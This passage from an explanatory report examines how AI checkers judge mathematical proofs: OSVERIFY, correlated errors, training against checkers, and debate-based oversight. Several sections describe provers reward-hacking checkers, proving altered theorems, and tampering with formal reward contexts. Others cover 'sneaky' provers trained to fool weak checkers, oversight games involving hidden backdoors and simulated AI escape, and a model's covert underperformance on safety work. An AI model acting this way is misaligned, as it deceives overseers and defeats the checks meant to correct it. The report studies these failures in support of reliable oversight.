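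Nie and colleagues also trained the validator to do this better. They collected 1,687 proposed errors in solutions to competition problems and labelled them as substantial or not. They labelled every proposed error in a valid solution as not substantial. For invalid solutions, the untrained validator voted five times on each proposed error, with access to the reference answer. The researchers labelled the error substantial if it got at least three votes and discarded it otherwise.

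During training, the validator saw neither the labels nor the reference answers, and earned a reward when its verdict matched the label. The proposer stayed the same. If a solution labeled valid contains an error, the validator earns a reward for dismissing a correct objection, and can learn to do so.

### How much OSVERIFY improves on voting

Nie and colleagues used two fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini, to imitate a checker working on problems beyond its ability. The next table gives catch rates for gpt-oss-120b when the filter may reject at most 5 per cent of valid solutions. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition solutions, and FirstProof-Eval contains 94 solutions to the problems from First Proof's first two rounds.

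| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| 16 votes | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVERIFY | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVERIFY with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means that the method could meet the limit only by accepting every solution. Compared with voting, OSVERIFY without training would send experts half as many invalid solutions on the two competition sets and about a third fewer on FirstProof-Eval. OSVERIFY also raised GPT-5-mini's catch rate from 58.1 to 82.9 per cent on Putnam100 and from 42.6 to 60.0 per cent on FirstProof-Eval.

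Extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. When each method could use about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, voting caught 41.4 per cent of invalid solutions, OSVERIFY caught 86.2 per cent, and OSVERIFY with the trained validator caught 94.8 per cent.

Training helped most on Putnam100, which resembles much of the training data. Some of the gain may come from learning to trust official-looking prose, since all the valid solutions in Putnam100 are official and all the invalid ones come from AI models. The smaller improvement on FirstProof-Eval, from 58.0 to 62.3 per cent, is better evidence of mathematical skill because the training set included none of its problems.

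Training the validator slightly lowered the catch rate on Hard2Verify. The untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the substantial errors that the proposer found, so a better validator could add little. In most of the invalid solutions that were still missed, the proposer had not found a substantial error.

Some of the results are unstable. When Nie and colleagues resampled the models' recorded verdicts 2,000 times, the 70.4 per cent catch rate on Putnam100 had a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points. The filter may reject at most 5 per cent of valid solutions, which is only two of the 50, so a few votes about one valid solution can move the threshold a long way. When the limit was zero, the untrained system caught nothing on Putnam100, because at least one valid solution always had an objection that was rated substantial in all 16 votes. The trained validator caught 85.8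 per cent under the same limit.

These standard deviations do not include the uncertainty from the choice of test solutions. FirstProof-Eval has only 59 invalid solutions, which alone gives a catch rate of 58 per cent a standard error of about six points. Choosing the thresholds after seeing the test scores helps both voting and OSVERIFY, so the difference between their catch rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

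The validator can also judge objections from other systems. When Nie and colleagues combined it with block checking on Hard2Verify, the catch rate at a 5 per cent limit was 94.4 per cent, compared with 89.6 per cent for block checking with ordinary voting. OSVERIFY on its own caught 84.7 per cent, which suggests that block checking finds errors that OSVERIFY's proposer misses.

### Errors found in research papers

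To check current research, Nie and colleagues replaced the weak models with strong ones. They used OSVERIFY to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. OSVERIFY found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint that OpenAI's internal AI review had missed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

Liu (2026) adds in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the reviews used GPT-6 Astra and that the preprints came from OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts. About half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14.

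The 11 reviews are good evidence that AI checkers can find real mistakes in research papers, but they can't show what share of mistakes the checkers catch, because nobody knows how many other errors the papers contain. Neither Liu nor Nie and colleagues report how many false objections the experts had to dismiss. Since the papers' main conclusions survived, a reviewer should treat a rejection as a request for repair.

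OSVERIFY also found an error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it. Those rounds used Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Liu, who co-wrote both the draft and the paper on OSVERIFY. OSVERIFY used an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find the error, and suggested fixes for the three places the error affected.

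If each of the 12 rounds had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding the error, the chance that all of them missed it would be only 1.4 per cent. Either these models had a much lower chance of finding the error in each round, or the rounds tended to miss the same things. An older model's success also suggests that the checking method mattered, although one case could be luck.

Liu describes a similar case in a proof of a conjecture that Kamnitzer posed in 2022. GPT-6 Pro wrote the proof, a second AI tool reviewed it, and OSVERIFY then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVERIFY found another error that invalidated the proof.

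OSVERIFY does accept some proofs, including proofs of three previously open statements related to the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. Experts then confirmed these proofs. But the system's developers chose which of these cases to report.

Liu estimates that OSVERIFY takes one to five hours to check a paper or proof, which is comparable to the four to six hours one referee needed to read a First Proof solution. However, an expert does not have to spend time on the proof until OSVERIFY has produced its objections.

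### False alarms

A false alarm is an objection to something correct, or one that treats a harmless slip as a serious error. AI reviewers seem especially likely to raise false alarms about mathematics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of 12 AI review systems on 30 papers in astrophysics and machine learning, using both the original papers and versions with planted errors. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10 per cent on the original papers, and objections to mathematics were the main source of false alarms.

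Sometimes an apparent false alarm is the human grader's mistake. Huang and colleagues re-examined solutions that human graders had marked correct but their AI checkers had rejected. Of the 10 rejections by Gemini 3 Pro they examined, eight pointed to critical errors that the graders had overlooked, and two were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were nonsense.

The researchers did this review themselves, and its result favours their method. But problems set by experts also contain many errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch AI used AI-assisted review to check FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard maths problems, for mistakes. Epoch AI then revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42 per cent in total.

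Since the human labels were unreliable, Huang and colleagues also tested whether their checker's objections helped a model improve its proofs. Without feedback, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 17 when it revised its answers after up to 12 readings of the whole proof. With progressive checking, it scored 22 and used about a quarter fewer tokens than with repeated readings. These scores come from a single run on six problems, and on one of them the score fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of checking.

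The time a human reviewer spends on false alarms depends on how many there are and how precisely each one identifies the supposed error. If a report contains six objections and each takes 15 minutes to settle, an expert needs an hour and a half, much less time than it takes to read most research proofs. If 12 models each produce six different objections, the expert needs 18 hours and might as well read the proof. A validator that discards weak objections becomes more useful as the number of AI reviews grows.

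An objection is easier to use if it includes evidence. A good objection quotes the faulty step and gives a counterexample, or names the unmet condition of a theorem the proof uses. An expert can then check the objection without reading the rest of the proof.

### When several checkers agree

When several models find no error in a proof, how much more it can be trusted depends on whether they miss different errors, as with human reviewers. Suppose half of a set of proofs are valid, and three AI checkers accept every valid proof and each catch 70 per cent of the invalid ones. If their misses are independent, 97 per cent of the proofs that all three accept are valid.

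If a fifth of the invalid proofs instead contain errors that none of the three checkers can detect, that share falls to 83 per cent. Each checker could still catch 70 per cent of all invalid proofs by doing better on the rest, so individual test scores would not reveal that the checkers miss the same errors. Adding more checkers that also miss those errors would barely help.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they often give the same wrong answer. This is more common when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share an underlying design. Replacing an old checker with a more accurate one can therefore reduce the number of errors while making those that remain more like the other checkers' errors.

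Even a large panel of AI judges can make the same mistake. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares 32 AI judges with human labels on three sets of questions about everyday language. All 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 questions in one set, eight in another and four in the third. Independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such question per set. Some questions may be hard for everyone, or the human label may be wrong, so the result does not prove that the models share a particular flaw. Whatever the cause, a user who relies on the judges' agreement can still be misled.

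Some methods look for shared mistakes by asking models related questions and checking whether their answers contradict one another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this fails if the models make a mistake consistently, because their answers then don't conflict. For instance, if several checkers treat a theorem as true without one of its conditions, they may approve every step that uses the theorem and give consistent reasons.

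Using several models is still worthwhile, because they do not miss exactly the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A proof can also be invalid because it leaves out a case. However, Litvak did not count false alarms, and errors in psychology papers differ from errors in proofs.

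In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes a practice that fits this evidence. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically. The models' objections often save time, but Idrissi does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Reviewers can estimate how much a second AI checker's acceptance adds to the first by planting errors in correct proofs from the same field. If two checkers each find 28 of 40 planted errors, and their misses are independent, about four errors should escape both. If ten escape both, the second acceptance adds much less than it seems to. Reviewers should plant missing cases and missing conditions as well as false steps, and should use long proofs like those the checkers will face in practice.

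## What happens when the prover is stronger than its checker, or is trained against it?

Testing a checker on proofs with planted errors measures how well it does on proofs that were not written to fool it. The result can overstate the checker's reliability if the prover makes many attempts, revises them in response to objections, or trains on the checker's verdicts. The prover's arguments may also be too hard for a weak checker, such as a small model that people have tested thoroughly. If people instead use a checker as strong as the prover, they may be unable to judge its verdicts themselves.

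### Searching until something passes

A low rate of false acceptances can do a lot of harm if the prover keeps trying. Suppose a prover works on 100 problems, and each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of producing a valid proof for 50 of them and no chance for the rest. The checker accepts every valid proof and 1 per cent of invalid ones, independently each time. The prover stops working on a problem when the checker accepts a proof or the attempts run out.

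| Attempts allowed per problem | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.9 | 92% |
| 10 | 43.4 | 6.5 | 87% |
| 100 | 48.1 | 33.6 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 48% |

The checker is equally good in every row. By 100 attempts the prover has solved nearly every problem it can, and further attempts mostly give the checker more chances to accept a bad proof of a problem the prover cannot solve. The chance of accepting at least one such proof in 1,000 attempts stays below 5 per cent only if the checker accepts no more than about one invalid proof in 20,000. Anyone who receives an accepted proof therefore needs to know how many attempts came before it.

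Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument about computer programs checked by tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. If the tests pass some wrong programs, repeated sampling cannot raise accuracy above a fixed limit, no matter how much computation is used. With the models of 2024, the best number of attempts was often below 10 when wrong acceptances were penalized.

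The example assumes that attempts are independent. A prover that keeps making the same mistake gains less from extra attempts, but one that sees the checker's objections can gain more. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system that used repeated feedback from an internal grader, without further training, to revise its solutions to 30 olympiad-style problems. On 28 of them, it reached a solution that the grader gave full marks five times in a row. Another grader, which had a human solution for comparison, judged most of these solutions completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the failure to a loophole in the internal grader's instructions.

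The proposed remedy is to take a doubtful claim out of the proof and give it to fresh copies of the model without the persuasive argument around it. Some copies try to prove the claim and others try to disprove it. The full system, called Momus, scored 87.6 per cent on the same kind of problem, at about $9 per problem. A Princeton entry with the same name did badly in First Proof's second round, and success on olympiad problems may not carry over to research.

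A prover can also get past a checker by proving a different statement from the one it was given. *QED* (2026) describes models that altered a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case, and presented the result as the original theorem. Every step of such a proof may be valid, so a checker that looks only at the steps will accept it.

### Training on the checker's verdicts

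When reinforcement learning uses the checker's verdicts as the reward, an invalid proof that the checker accepts gets the same reward as a valid one. If such proofs are easier to write than valid ones, training can lead to reward hacking, in which the prover shifts towards invalid proofs while its acceptance rate rises.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how this can reinforce itself. Accepted errors influence each training step in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so their influence grows as they become more common. In simulations where 10 per cent of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness improved along with reward. When 30 per cent were wrong at the start, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50 per cent it declined throughout.

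They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

No one could have found this from the training record alone. The record contains the answers and the checker's verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of such a record is guaranteed to detect the accepted errors, or to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. The proof assumes that the checker's verdicts are the only evidence about correctness, but a person who reads the answers adds new evidence.

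Even partial human review could help a lot. Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of accepted answers and changed the training to make the errors they found less likely. Correctness rose to 95.2 per cent, compared with 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted answer. But these audits were always right and took almost no effort, because a program had the correct digits. If a training step uses 2,000 proofs and the checker accepts a tenth of them, auditing a quarter of those would take 50 expert readings per step.

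Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this outside mathematics in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using models that explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out exactly which facts determined each decision. One flawed checker rewarded explanations for citing enough facts but did not penalize them for citing irrelevant ones. The model trained against it learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three determined the decision. The flawed checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871 on average.

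Random errors in the checker mostly weakened the training. A checker that looked only at the final decision soon gave every answer full marks, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had tested each checker on explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse of two. The checker that ignored padding did so 21 per cent of the time. This error rate, whether the checker scored too high or too low, and how quickly its scores reached the maximum together predicted which kind of failure would follow, but did not reliably predict how severe it would be.

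### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a checker and a prover together

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses an AI checker's scores as the reward for writing informal proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof scored 0. The checker learned to list a proof's problems and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

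A checker can earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it invents the error it cites. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the checker's reports and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with an invented explanation earned little. The reports' average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, but those grades came from the meta-verifier itself.

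The prover writes a proof and then assesses it. Its reward, provided it follows the required format, is

0.76 × (checker's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the prover's own score) × (quality of its self-assessment)

If the checker scores a proof 0, the prover receives a reward of 0.24 for also scoring it 0 and explaining the flaw well, but nothing for scoring it as perfect. If the checker scores the proof 0.5, the prover receives up to 0.62 for also scoring it 0.5 and at most 0.50 for scoring it as perfect. The prover therefore gets a higher reward for reporting errors, as long as the checker also finds them.

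The incentive for the prover to grade its own proof honestly reverses when the checker misses an error, because the formula rewards agreement with the checker. If the checker gives a fatally flawed proof a score of 1, a prover that also gives it 1 can earn the full reward of 1, while a prover that correctly scores it 0 earns only 0.76.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and the checker needed new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the checker many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier confirm or reject the problems it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof was labelled correct. The remaining proofs went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, automatic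 labels replaced human ones entirely, and in quality checks they agreed well with expert judgment.

Repeated checking helps only with errors that the checker sometimes detects. If the checker never detects some type of error, proofs with that error are labelled correct however many times they are checked, and the next checker learns to accept them.

Human graders assessed the finished system's best proofs, and their grades are better evidence than the checker's own scores. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. During its search, each candidate proof was checked 64 times. On the problems it fully solved, its best proofs passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. Training against an AI checker can therefore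 produce valid proofs of hard competition problems, at least when experts supply the first labels.

### What later systems changed

Later systems reused much of this method, and their results show how far AI grades can differ from human ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a smaller model from NVIDIA, also tested DeepSeekMath-V2 on 30 olympiad-style problems with an AI grader. Averaging 64 AI grades gave DeepSeekMath-V2 a score of 73.8 per cent, almost 12 points above the human rating. Another rule for combining the grades gave 57.7 per cent, about 4 points below the human rating.

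Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained a larger NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with largely the same reward, minus the part for self-assessment. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It made 384 attempts at each problem in the opening round of its search and accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 readings by two versions of the model.

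This strict rule makes sense because a false acceptance can end the search with a bad proof, while a false rejection usually only delays it, since the proof stays available for revision. Moshkov and colleagues tested the rule on 300 difficult proofs, using a jury of three models from other companies as the standard. The rule accepted 1.1 per cent of the proofs that the jury labelled incorrect and rejected 81.3 per cent of those labelled correct. Requiring only 14 favourable readings out of 16 raised the false acceptance rate to 17 per cent.

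Unanimity did not remove every error. One accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refuted its answer. Three versions of the model had each read the proof eight times and given it full marks every time.

A similar error occurred at the olympiad. The system's internal checker and the outside jury both estimated the system's total at about 32 points, close to the official 30. The difference came entirely from problems 3 and 6, where both gave credit that the official graders did not. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. Because the estimated total was only about two points too high, it can make the checkers look more reliable than they were on the two hardest problems.

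Models can exploit rewards based on formal proofs too. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a model learned to tamper with the context around the target theorem and did so until its developers fixed the reward.

### Writing proofs that a weak checker can follow

Developers can also train the prover to write for a weaker reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school arithmetic problems. They trained a large model to play two roles, rewarding the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller checker and the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did the same. After each round, they trained the checker on new solutions from both roles to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

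Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the checker, and its mistakes became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues also gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. When the researchers trained a model only to get correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. Over the rounds, the helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge and the sneaky prover's became harder, although the finding about the sneaky prover came from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

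Training the prover to be clear made it less accurate, which Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The helpful prover got about 60 per cent of the problems right, compared with about 80 per cent for a model trained only for correctness.

The size of the checker also mattered. The method worked when the checker's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training with the method became unstable. When the checker was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool and the solutions were hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the checker's mistakes. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases.

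Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of the loss of accuracy. They trained one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions for a weak checker without changing the answer. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for the originals and 22.3 per cent for Kim and Lee's version of the older method. The older method may have done badly partly because its model had to write the solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

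Separating the two jobs suits research mathematics, where a prover may need a long and messy search before it can write a clear proof. But both experiments depended on known final answers to set the rewards and to define what the sneaky model had to avoid, and open problems have no known answers. Someone would also have to check that a rewritten proof still proves the same theorem, because comparing final answers would not reveal a changed argument.

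### How large a gap can a checker cope with?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. Each model received a separate rating for each side, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

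1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues related these ratings to general ability, using scores from a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. The relationship depends on the game. The overseer can keep up if general ability improves oversight faster than evasion, but each new generation is harder to oversee if evasion improves faster.

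Oversight can also proceed in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point rating advantage in some game when both sides have equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. Against an opponent 400 points more able, the overseer wins half the time. With one intermediate model 200 points up, the overseer at each stage has a 200-point advantage and wins 76 per cent of the time. Both stages must succeed, so the overall chance is 58 per cent. Using four stages would lower it to 52 per cent, because each stage adds another chance of failure.

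Engels and colleagues used the best number of stages for each game to estimate how often oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 points above the original overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a deliberately hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
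| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely above the 50 per cent that a judge would get by guessing.

None of the games involves mathematics, so these percentages do not predict how well a weak checker can judge proofs. A proof checker can work through an argument one step at a time, which a player in Mafia cannot do. The models were also acting out roles, and the estimates for several stages come from games with only one stage. Backdoor Code is the game closest to proof checking. More able models did better at it, but mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Among working programs, a stronger model's hidden flaw was no more likely to escape notice.

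*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that checkers had more trouble detecting ordinary mistakes when they came from stronger models. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones could miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake. A checker that relies on surface signs of confusion will therefore become much less useful as provers improve.

Weaker checkers can still be useful on hard mathematics, as OSVERIFY's results with fairly weak models showed. *AdvancedMathBench* describes a 35-billion-parameter checker trained to give explanations that match experts' analysis. The checker accepts a proof only after eight favourable readings. On proofs held back from training, its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 82.1 out of 100, well above GPT-5.5's. Training a model to check proofs can evidently partly make up for weaker general ability.

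Those tests did not use a prover trained to fool the checker. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studied such training and found that, within one family of models, weaker judges were exploited faster. The exploits did not seem to depend on the judges' poor arithmetic, since arithmetic slips appeared in 10 of 40 cases under the smallest judge and 9 of 40 under the largest, so giving a weak checker a calculator would probably not solve the problem.

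### When should people trust a stronger checker?

If a checker is more capable than the people relying on it, they can still test it on cases where they know the answer, starting with planted errors. If it catches 59 out of 59 planted errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of errors of that kind. But a prover trained against the checker tends to produce errors the checker misses, and these may not be among the kinds people thought to plant.

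Asking the prover to prove false statements is a harder test of the checker and needs little expert time. A mathematician can remove a necessary condition from a theorem, confirm with a counterexample that the new statement is false, and ask the prover to prove it. Any proof the checker accepts must be wrong, so nobody has to find the faulty step. The prover should get as many attempts and as much feedback as in normal use. Showing that a checker accepts fewer than one invalid proof in 20,000 would take about 60,000 invalid proofs, all rejected, which is possible only with an automatic source of invalid proofs.

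This test can overstate how well the checker finds flaws in proofs, because the checker may find the counterexample and reject the statement without noticing the flaw in the proof. Including faulty proofs of true statements helps address this. The test also needs known valid proofs because, as *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out, a checker near the limit of its competence can reject sound arguments as well as miss flawed ones.

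In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. A checker's test score may therefore not reflect how it behaves on every kind of work. Mixing test cases with ordinary proofs in the same format makes it harder for a model to treat the two differently.

Later expert verdicts are the most direct evidence of a checker's accuracy, because they concern the proofs that people want to use. They are useful only if somebody records the checker's verdict before the expert reads the proof, and if experts also read some of the rejected proofs. Verdicts on hard proofs need to be counted separately, since Nemotron's checker was nearly right about the total but wrong about the two problems where its judgment mattered most. A checker's good record also goes out of date when developers retrain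 the prover, because the new prover may make different errors.

Another safeguard is to keep one checker out of training. If the training checker's acceptance rate rises while the separate checker's stays flat, the prover is probably exploiting the training checker. Moshkov and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the separate checker, and the scores it gave rose along with the training reward. This suggests that their prover was really improving, although the shared errors at the olympiad show that agreement between checkers does not guarantee this.

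A checker from another developer is more likely to have different weaknesses, but this isn't guaranteed. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared pairs of models on three sets of questions. On general-knowledge questions, a checker of the same size from a different family did as well as a much stronger one. On grade-school mathematics, the size of the gap in ability made no clear difference. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* cites an experiment in which models trained on an AI judge's verdicts raised their pass rate on grade-school mathematics without becoming more accurate, and judges from other families also accepted their wrong answers. Experts therefore still need to read a random sample of the proofs that both checkers accept.

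## Can questioning an AI extend a reviewer beyond their own competence?

A reviewer who cannot follow a proof can still settle a claim by asking the prover the right questions. Suppose a colour-blind reviewer has two balls that look the same to them, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The reviewer hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the prover whether they have changed places. If the colours differ, the prover is right every time. If they don't, the prover can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is less than one in a million.

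Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. It must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover, however capable, can convince the checker of a false claim except with small probability. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that one prover can convince a fast checker of the result of any computation that uses a reasonable amount of memory, even if the checker would need billions of years to run the computation itself.

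Shamir's method needs a complete description of the computation, but checking an informal proof depends partly on human judgment. Theorists model a judgment as a call to an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. For example, the checker might ask an expert whether a paragraph justifies its conclusion. The aim is to make far fewer of these time-consuming calls than a full reading would take. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that results like Shamir's do not carry over to computations with oracle calls, and that this led researchers to study debates between two provers.

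### Two provers and one judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human then judges which system gave the most true, useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors.

Counting primes shows how little the judge may have to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, and Bob says that she is wrong. Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob chooses the half he thinks she has miscounted. They repeat this with the chosen half until only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

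| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 2 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 57 is prime, and the judge can reject it because 57 = 3 × 19. The judge has checked six additions and one number. At each stage, Alice's two new counts had to add up to the wrong count she was defending, so at least one of them also had to be wrong. If she had started with the true count, 18, she could have given correct counts at every stage and won. For all the numbers up to a trillion, 40 splits would be enough.

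Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe the power of debate. A fast judge who hears from only one side can settle problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Hearing a debate lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. The debaters play the game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score. The theorem assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy for what real systems might do.

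A later result bounds how much of the debate the judge has to read. In a method called cross-examination, Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob names one step he says is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for a computation with s elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a billion operations this is 33 bits. Thirty of them identify the step Bob named, and the other three are Alice's values for that step's two inputs and its result.

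In a 400-step proof, the judge would read only the step Bob chose, instead of sampling steps at random. But the theorem measures the judge's work in bits rather than hours. The disputed step may be an estimate that takes a specialist an afternoon to check, or may use terms the judge doesn't know.

This method depends on Bob objecting when Alice's proof is wrong. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where this holds. Chen and colleagues say debate needs two AI systems with equal abilities and proper incentives to debate, one of which is telling the truth. If Alice and Bob are versions of the same model, they may share a blind spot, as three versions of Nemotron did when they all accepted the same invalid symmetry argument. Bob would then raise no objection, and the judge would accept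 a false proof.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could win the dispute about primes because he could count the primes in each half himself. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. They ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, and dishonest debaters could still do this after several rule changes to deal with evasive and ambiguous answers.

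Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. In a slightly adapted version, Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X, and none between X and its square root. One of these statements is false, since the smaller factor must lie in one range or the other. Bob knows that Alice is wrong but not which statement to challenge. If he could always tell which statement was false, he could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times.

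Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because Bob can explain why his test is much easier to trust than Alice's search. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Honest arguments were long, reaching around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. In one of them, the largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim.

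A dishonest debater can build a flawed argument without knowing where its error will be. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong, then supports that claim with another chosen the same way. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have assumed enough false claims to support almost any answer.

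In mathematics, Bob has a good reply if he knows a counterexample, because it refutes Alice's conclusion whatever her argument is. If he only suspects that one of 1,000 steps is wrong, he can say only that any particular step has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic could say the same about a valid proof, and the judge would have to read nearly every step to tell the two cases apart. Alice doesn't need to hide the error deliberately for this to happen. AI systems in First Proof buried crucial mistakes in tedious calculations, which makes Bob's search just as hard.

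Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can establish an argument only if the argument is small enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or if it stays correct unless it has many flaws.

### Two ways to limit hidden flaws

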